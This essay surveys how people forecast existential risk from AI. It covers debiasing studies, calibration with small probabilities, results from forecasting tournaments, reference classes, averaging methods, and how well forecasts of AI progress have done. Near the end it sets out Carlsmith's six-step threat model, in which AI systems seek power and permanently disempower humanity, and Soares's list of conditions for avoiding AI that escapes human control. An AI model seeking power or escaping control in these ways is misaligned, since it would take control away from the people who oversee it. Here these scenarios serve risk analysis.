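Other training targets particular biases instead of forecasting in general. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested such training on people whose work resembles estimating AI risk (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, 2025). They recruited 71 contributors to a European country's national risk assessment, which covers a wide range of threats to society, and 118 master's students in risk-related programmes. Only 56 of the contributors and 116 of the students gave valid answers both before and after the training.

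Participants first answered reasoning puzzles, including versions of the four-card task. They then heard a 15-minute lecture on bias and worked as a group through Carter Racing, a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The lecture and the case took about 40 minutes in total. Participants then answered a second set of puzzles.

Analysts and students both showed less confirmation bias after the training, and improved by similar amounts. The analysts were less biased than the students throughout, even on puzzles unrelated to risk. This is rare evidence that professional experience offers some protection, though it was far from complete. On a scale from 0 (no biased answers) to 1 (all answers biased), the analysts' average never fell below 0.35. Both groups also showed the bias blind spot before and after the training, and its size had no detectable relation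 to how biased their answers were.

The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the training. Participants spent up to 40 minutes on the first set of logic puzzles, and that practice alone may have helped them on the second. Half the participants got the sets in reverse order, so the improvement was not due to an easier second set. The researchers also scored answers to puzzles, not forecasts, and an analyst who gets better at the puzzles may still give the same probability of a pandemic as before.

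Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite two earlier papers in support of such sessions. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session improved decisions, and Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge reported in 2019 that the benefit extended to decisions in the field. Morewedge and Scopelliti also worked on the study of risk analysts, so the favourable evidence comes largely from the same small group of researchers.

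A separate team found much less benefit. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015), Aczel, Bago and colleagues randomly assigned 154 Hungarian students to one of two versions of a three-hour course or to no training, and retested everyone four weeks later. The only improvement was on a combined score for statistical errors, such as ignoring the size of a sample. They detected none for overconfidence, anchoring (letting an arbitrary first number influence an estimate), framing, sunk costs or outcome bias. The study tested each of these with only one question, and each group had about 50 students, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Yet 46% of the trained students said they had since made everyday decisions differently, which suggests that self-reports are a poor guide to whether training worked.

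An hour of training helped the Good Judgment volunteers for most of a year, while three hours had little effect on Aczel's students a month later. A likely reason is that the volunteers kept forecasting and seeing their scores. If so, regular forecasting may work better than a one-off workshop, though no trial has compared the two directly.

### Where practice can build good judgment

People with very good calibration tend to have stable patterns to learn from and quick feedback, which are also Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. Mellers and colleagues list as examples meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players predicting whether they will make a contract, and racetrack bettors. Kahneman and Klein added that feeling confident is not a reliable sign that a judgment is correct, which is why the exercise checks confidence against answers.

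Forecasters in tournaments get feedback that people estimating existential risk from AI lack, but on different questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions, which experts write to be unambiguous, do not reflect how messy real situations are. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, shares some of this doubt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes tournaments as misaligned with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

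Small probabilities also make calibration hard to check. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether events she calls 1% likely happen 1% of the time. If they do, and the events are independent, the chance that none of them happens in *n* forecasts is 0.99ⁿ, which is still 37% after 100 forecasts. She needs 299 forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen.

She would still learn little from seeing one event. In 300 forecasts she should expect about three events if the true chance is 1% and about six if it is 2%, and luck could easily hide the difference. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project answered an average of 65 questions in the second year. At that rate, she would need more than four years to make 300 forecasts, even if every question concerned a 1% event. For events with a one-in-a-thousand chance, she would need about 3,000 forecasts.

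The Brier score makes this worse because the average penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. Saying 3% when the truth is 1% adds an average penalty of 0.0004, the same as saying 52% when the truth is 50%. But if the estimate is of human extinction, saying 3% instead of 1% overstates the risk threefold.

A rare event can also make good forecasters look bad. In 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to steady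 forecasts of about 15% and 19%. One surprise cannot show that the trained teams were wrong to give the lower probability.

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. Commenters on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. One commenter suspected that the low-probability examples in the odds version caused the gap. Another thought that percentages encourage answers between 1 and 99. A researcher can check her own estimate for this effect by asking whether she would defend "1 in 50" as readily as "2%".

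### A tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute directly tested whether short-term forecasting skill bears on judgments of long-term risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, a name the Good Judgment Project gave to the top 2% of its first-year forecasters. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

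By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group, as individuals, beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or things that change slowly.

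AI was an exception to the rule that little changes. The institute scored four questions on AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The result on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The result on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
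| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 4. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65, but this would overstate the evidence because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Their combined strength is closer to that of one result than of four.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Both groups overestimated the progress that green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would make by 2024, and the experts were further off. They expected the machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters expected 0.32, but the actual figure was 0.01. A forecaster who usually expects little change will do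 well on most subjects but badly on the one changing fastest.

The institute then compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. Short-run skill may have no bearing on long-range estimates, or 38 questions may measure skill too roughly to reveal a connection. Either way, a good record on short-term questions does not yet justify claiming a more accurate p(doom), though more questions will have answers in 2030.

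Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suspect bias among the most worried participants, who made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. The researchers consider this consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when they are less likely to face embarrassing feedback. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks the danger will come from systems much more capable than today's has no reason to expect anything unusual in the next two years. The same pattern would appear in someone who dismisses the risk and makes sensible forecasts for next year but careless ones for 2100.

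### Predicting what other people will say

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the tournament's organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, hoping that doing this well would require understanding the other side's arguments. On average, those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) reports that, among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

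There is some support for using predictions of what superforecasters would say as a stand-in for accuracy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people rewarded for making these predictions gave more accurate answers than people who relied on introspection, and almost as accurate answers as people rewarded directly for being right. This shows that the incentive makes people think harder, but not that the people who best predict others also hold the best beliefs.

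People tend to assume that others think roughly as they do, and this tendency alone could produce the tournament's result. Suppose most participants put the chance of extinction at about 1%. A person who also says 1%, and assumes that others agree, will predict their forecasts almost perfectly without understanding anyone's argument. A person who says 30% and guesses that others say 10% will predict badly, even if 30% is right. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. That error should worry anyone who treats agreement among friends as evidence, but it doesn't show that the believers' own forecasts were wrong.

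*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on the prospect of conscious computers, also found no reliable link between participants' skill at predicting their peers and their other answers. Of about 50 correlations, four were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The survey's measure of this skill was crude, since it had only two questions on predicting peers.

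Clancy, an economist studying whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered pandemics, had another reason to trust the superforecasters' lower figures. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. Worry about AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, so general pessimism or optimism seems to affect people's estimates of both AI and natural disasters. Clancy thinks that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes, while superforecasters who were too optimistic would have found out from their scores. He therefore gave the superforecasters about a 75% chance of being right, mainly with biological risks in mind.

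The 2025 scoring, which came after he wrote, weakens this argument as it applies to AI. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress despite their record, so feedback on elections and missile tests evidently corrects a person's general outlook less than he supposed. But the asteroid comparison is still a useful check for an individual. A researcher who finds that her estimates of every danger are high, or that all of them are low, has some reason to think her temperament is influencing her estimate for AI.

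### Technical and political questions

Practice on questions about AI itself may help less than some forecasters' strong records suggest. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters of AI earned their reputation mainly on technical questions, by extending trends in computing power and performance even when the results sounded like science fiction. ("Alpha" is an investor's word for an edge over the market.) How AI turns out now depends increasingly on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture, which have no smooth trends to extend.

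Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological camps, and AI that shifts people's political views. The propaganda was milder than he feared, and he says he was probably wrong about political persuasion. Nardo sees the same split between technical and political predictions in *AI 2027*, a later forecast by Kokotajlo and others, which was roughly on track technically but wrong about Chinese policy.

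Two forecasts with one author in common are a small sample, and a reader looking for a pattern could easily find one. Still, the political and cultural misses on Nardo's list all predicted more upheaval than happened, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament expected too little technical progress. A researcher who has learned from the technical record that change comes faster than cautious forecasts predict could apply that lesson to governments and voters, where it has mostly been wrong so far. Nardo expects politics to change faster from now on, so the opposite lesson, that politics changes less than people predict, may not hold either.

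Any estimate of existential risk from AI includes guesses about people, such as whether companies will slow down, whether governments will cooperate, and how the public will react to an accident. In the ten invented forecasts above, the researcher's three successes at 80% were all about a lab's products, and her two failures were about a parliament and a treaty. The three product forecasts average 0.04 and the two political ones 0.64, a difference that her overall score of 0.22 doesn't show. If the pattern held up over many more forecasts, she should trust her predictions of what the next model can do far more than her predictions of how governments will respond.

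## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Of the ten rules the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers, only the use of comparison classes was clearly linked to better accuracy. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had explained the idea behind that rule in a 1993 essay on managers' decisions, which contrasted two ways of forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view thinks about the case itself, such as the plan and the obstacles. Someone who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out.

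### The outside view

One of the essay's examples was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Members guessed they would need another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert, who had just made an optimistic guess himself, recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

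Forecasters call the method reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one (other curriculum teams).
2. Find out how those cases ended (40% failed, and the rest took seven to ten years).
3. Place the new case within that range (slightly below average).
4. Adjust the result if there is strong evidence that the case is unusual.

The method corrects the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects have gone. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55.

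Large building projects provide far more data. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 45% for rail and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg later used such records to calculate how much British transport planners should add to their budgets. A rail project needed an extra 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and an extra 57% to have an 80% chance. Planners could apply these figures without having to guess what would go wrong.

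Flyvbjerg blames many overruns on promoters who understate costs to win approval, so the method can correct for deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism. But it works for railways because hundreds have been built, their final costs are known, and new ones resemble old ones.

### What the past suggests about AI

No record exists of how often superhuman AI leads to disaster, so people look for comparable cases. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of them to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) far more capable than people would cause human extinction. The table gives his figures for the 50 years after such a system appears. The last two columns show two different averages of the estimates within each class.

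| Reference class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats of extinction, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Products with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Inventions that people feared | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Species that met a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |

Displaced species are the most alarming comparison. About half of the species of megafauna (large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If superhuman AI would be to people what people were to mammoths, 50% is a natural starting point for the chance of human extinction. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaged over all eight, the figure falls to about 6%, and over the 450 or so species of primate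 it falls to 0.1%. Joe Carlsmith similarly points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. People may also get to design AI, whereas mammoths had no say in the design of humans.

Feared inventions look more reassuring, since none has wiped out humanity. But with no extinctions to count, a forecaster can't calculate a rate directly, so the estimate depends on the number of cases and what the forecaster assumed beforehand. Freitas-Groff uses a standard assumption for unknown rates, which gives an estimate of 0.5 / (*n* + 1) after *n* inventions without an extinction. His estimates range from 6.3%, for about seven cases, to 0.6%, for about 81, depending on whether he counts broad categories or individual inventions. The record is also weak evidence against large risks. If each of seven categories had carried a 49% chance of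 extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all, and people can only look back at the record if humanity survived.

The agricultural and industrial revolutions are precedents for enormous change without extinction. There are only two of them, so the same formula would give 0.5 / 3, or 17%, and that figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. They are more useful for judging how large AI's effects might be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would match electricity, 24% that it would match agriculture and 11% that it would match the rise of humans. The rise of humans also displaced other species, so someone who gives AI an 11% chance of matching it already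 gives some weight to the comparison with displaced species.

Comparing AI with hazardous industries and products suggests that it will fail often, in ways people can survive and repair. There is plenty of data on these cases, but little of it concerns anything like extinction. Freitas-Groff's range is so wide because it mixes car recalls and withdrawn drugs with the cancer risk that US regulators consider acceptable. Trends in AI capability can help estimate when AI will be able to do something, which is a different question.

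### Averaging the answers

Freitas-Groff's overall estimate of the probability of extinction within 50 years is about 4% if he takes the arithmetic mean across the reference classes and 0.03% if he takes the geometric mean, a difference of more than a factor of 100.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose a researcher accepts three classes that give 0.01%, 1% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.01% + 1% + 30%) / 3 = 10.3%

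For the geometric mean of odds, she converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three together and takes the cube root:

(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.4286)^(1/3) = 0.0076

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.75%.

The arithmetic mean is correct if she thinks one of the classes is the right one and gives each a one-in-three chance. The 30% class then contributes ten percentage points, and the smallest estimate hardly matters. The geometric mean is suitable if she thinks each class gives a distorted estimate of the same true odds, and each estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Low estimates strongly affect the geometric mean. If the first class gave one in a million instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.16%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%. A single estimate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Freitas-Groff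 replaced his zeros with the next-lowest value.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that arithmetic means mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. In a forum discussion of the essay, he called the geometric mean of odds a sound default but granted that there was also a reasonable case for simple averages.

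For classes as different as these, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. In Field's survey, experts divided between seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone unsure which view is right is unsure which class applies, and blending the classes into one compromise would misrepresent that doubt. The researcher can believe that the true risk is probably 1% or less, since two of her three classes imply this, and still have a credence of 10%. The weight she gives to the 30% class matters most. If she weights the classes 60%, 30% and 10%, with the 30% class last, her average falls to 3.3%.

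### Letting the bias back in

The outside view is meant to protect a forecaster from wishful details, but the forecaster still chooses the reference class, how to count cases and how to average them. A worried person can compare AI with the extinction of mammoths, a relaxed one can compare it with past panics about technology, and both can sincerely claim to follow the evidence. Critics call this "reference-class tennis".

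Freitas-Groff replies that the game is still informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and the game shows which ones a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. In his data, any high estimate of extinction risk relies heavily on the fate of other species. He treats the classes as a starting point for discussion and recommends adjusting the estimate for specific arguments.

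A researcher can limit the bias by deciding which reference classes to include, and how to average them, before looking up any frequencies. If she already knows how a class turned out, she can ask whether she would still consider it relevant had the outcome been the opposite. For example, someone who cites the extinction of the mammoths can ask whether she would have cited them had they survived.

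Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the phrase "outside view" has become a source of bias. His *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several methods, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. Studies of reference class forecasting don't test whether a feeling that something is weird makes a good forecast, but calling both an "outside view" makes them seem equally well supported.

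Kokotajlo's most relevant example is bias correction. A person who notices that AI researchers tend to expect rapid progress may add some years to her own forecast and call this the outside view. But she chose the size of the correction by intuition and ignored any biases that point the other way. Kokotajlo adds that past cases are most useful when there are many of them, so the lack of any previous AGI is a reason to rely less on the outside view. He recommends replacing the phrase "outside view" with the name of the method used. Someone comparing AI with the rise of humans would say "analogy", since one case is too few for a reference class.

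### The argument that no class will do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting past cases, deducing it from a reliable model, or pointing to a good forecasting record. They think all three methods fail for human extinction caused by AI.

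Narayanan and Kapoor see the fit between a case and its reference class as a matter of degree. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which past data an insurer uses, which is good enough to set a price. Political events fit less well. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but Philip Tetlock suggests that a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Human extinction caused by AI fits much worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

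Nobody has a model of technological progress and government comparable to the one for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record cannot fill the gap, because errors about rare events barely affect forecasting scores. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the truth. The other never gives a probability below 1%, and so greatly overstates the rarest risks. Their Brier scores differ only on the 1% of events with a probability below 0.01, where the average difference is 0.01²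 / 3. Over all events the difference is about 0.0000003, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to detect it.

That number is so large because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 questions would give the truthful forecaster a 95% chance of a better score. If every event had a probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough, which would take about twelve years at the Good Judgment volunteers' pace. The error is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has such a record, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

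The Brier score is as bad at detecting underestimates of small probabilities as it is at detecting overestimates. A forecaster who rounds every probability below 1% down to zero gets the same average penalty as one who rounds them all up to 1%. The logarithmic score, which some forecasting sites use, gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this penalty encourages forecasters to report the high end of their range. They also note that people who believe in AI's power are more likely to join the field, and that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among safety researchers.

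They find the reasons people might underestimate the risk less persuasive, and leave them aside because advocates use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom and so carry the burden of proof. This may be a fair rule for governments, but someone trying to find out what is true has to look for errors in both directions.

Critics have accepted parts of the argument but disputed what follows from it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would increase the risk, but Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay at the site then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies should also help if it is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating beliefs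 as probabilities because this makes it possible to track who forecasts AI progress well.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, agrees that governments should generally rely on established science, and fears that looser standards would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI regulation. But she says that "speculative" does not mean "wrong". Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly 80 years before most scientists agreed. She thinks waiting that long for agreement about AI could be fatal.

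Another reader of the original essay raised a problem that applies whichever class a forecaster picks. A probability of AI catastrophe depends on an assumption about how hard people will try to prevent it, and two forecasters who use the same past cases may make different assumptions. The chance of an asteroid strike has a clear meaning if nobody does anything about it. The same assumption is less clear for AI, which is dangerous only because of what people do, and which companies make more controllable as a normal part of building products.

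Narayanan and Kapoor show that no past frequency can support a precise figure for AI risk. That is a reason to hold a wide range of estimates, including high ones, because a risk with no reference class is not necessarily small.

### How the method has done on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because these events are neither unique nor rare, so forecasters can test the outside view on them. A forecaster can predict from past values by assuming either that nothing changes or that the trend continues. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, algorithms based on each assumption did well across all subjects, but the two assumptions lead to very different forecasts about AI.

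Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the predictions that 421 people made in a survey around the start of 2025. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The second column of the table shows the predictions you would get by assuming that nothing changes.

| Measure | Value at time of survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
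|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
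| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong for the first six rows and close to right for the last. Forecasters who expected rapid improvement did well on most of the benchmarks, and some of those who underestimated progress on Cybench had not extrapolated its past trend.

Revenue forecasts show the limits of extending trends. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, to between $13 billion and $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

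Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over a longer period, many of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Todd joined in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the test's hard questions by 2030.

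The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. In spring 2026 the horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which still looked on track in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

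Mathematics produced the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem and arguably the most famous of all (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

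Todd's results are less independent than they look, because most of them reflect the same surge in AI capability. Not all forecasts were too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and the people in the Epoch AI survey overestimated public concern. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about capabilities. Todd says it would have worked well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18.

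He attributes his errors to having two trends to choose from, an older one and a faster one that began in 2024. He was unsure whether the faster trend would last and often forecast a value halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. Deciding how much of the past to include in a trend is the same kind of choice as picking a reference class, and it leaves the same room for bias. With trends, though, forecasters find out which one was right within months, when the next model is released.

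Todd also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test score. While scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years, but someone who assumes a gain of two points every six months expects 10%.

Forecasters can also check whether their revisions keep going in the same direction. If an estimate already reflects the evidence, the next revision should be about as likely to go up as down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, estimated an even chance that AI would beat people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the estimate from a similar survey a year before. The panel's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026. One revision is weak evidence, but a researcher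 whose dates have moved closer three or four times in a row is probably still predicting dates that are too late, and one whose predicted disasters keep moving further away is probably predicting dates that are too early.

### Why capability does not settle the risk

Someone who underestimated AI progress has good reason to expect more of it, but this should change their estimate of catastrophe only to the extent that that estimate depended on slow progress. The panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A researcher who accepts these figures and thinks the two scenarios equally likely should estimate 3%. If the news from mathematics convinces her that progress will be rapid, she should move to 5%. The change is proportionally larger for 2030, where the figures are 0.08% and 1%.

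The move from 3% to 5% is small beside the gap between people who put the risk near zero and people who put it above 90%. Most of that gap must come from beliefs about what happens once AI is very capable, such as whether developers can control it. The Epoch AI survey offers some evidence that forecasting benchmarks tests something other than these beliefs. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%, and their good forecasts of FrontierMath are not evidence for or against that figure.

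In their written reasons, the optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Past cases may be more useful for this question. AI benchmarks provide no evidence on it, but the history of hazardous industries does, because it includes many accidents and a record of how long governments took to respond to each.

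## Does splitting the risk into steps give a better number?

No set of past cases covers the whole route from today's AI to a catastrophe, but some cover parts of it, such as how governments react to accidents. Forecasters can use each set where it fits through decomposition, which means splitting the risk into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities.

Splitting the risk into steps appeals to people who worry about bias because dread or optimism can easily determine a single overall guess, while there is usually some evidence that bears on a narrow question. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, adds that the method makes people think the steps through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. He points out that businesses routinely estimate sales this way, from the share of people who pass each stage on the way to buying, with fairly good results. But a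 business can count how many customers passed each stage last month, and AI risk forecasters have no comparable data.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known decomposition of AI risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, and that make plans with an accurate picture of what power would do for them. He estimates the chance that such systems permanently disempower humanity against its will by 2070. He splits this estimate into steps, and the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened.

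| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
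| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that skip one of the steps, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he entered his lowest and highest plausible figures for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so splitting the risk into steps had not stopped his feelings from affecting the number.

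Splitting the risk did make disagreements easier to find. One reviewer of the report gave the same answers as Carlsmith for steps 2, 3 and 4, but 25% for step 1, 20% for step 5 and 50% for step 6. Those three answers were each roughly half of Carlsmith's, which made the reviewer's total 0.5% instead of 5%. Discussing those three steps is much easier than discussing the two totals.

### Fifteen conditions for survival

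In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, instead lists about 15 things that have to go right to avoid catastrophe. For example, a leading developer must have enough time to make its system safe, researchers must find every lethal problem in advance, and the developer's staff must tell real solutions from fake ones and avoid leaking the technology. He puts the risk of catastrophe within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only AI that escapes human control, not deliberate misuse.

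Soares doesn't assign a probability to each condition, but when the list is long, even an optimist can end up with a low overall probability. Someone who thinks each of 15 independent conditions is 85% likely to be met should put the chance of meeting all of them at about 9%.

If a researcher finds every question about AI hard and answers 60% each time, her estimate of the risk depends almost entirely on how she sets up the problem.

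| Number of steps | Risk if catastrophe needs every step | Risk if survival needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
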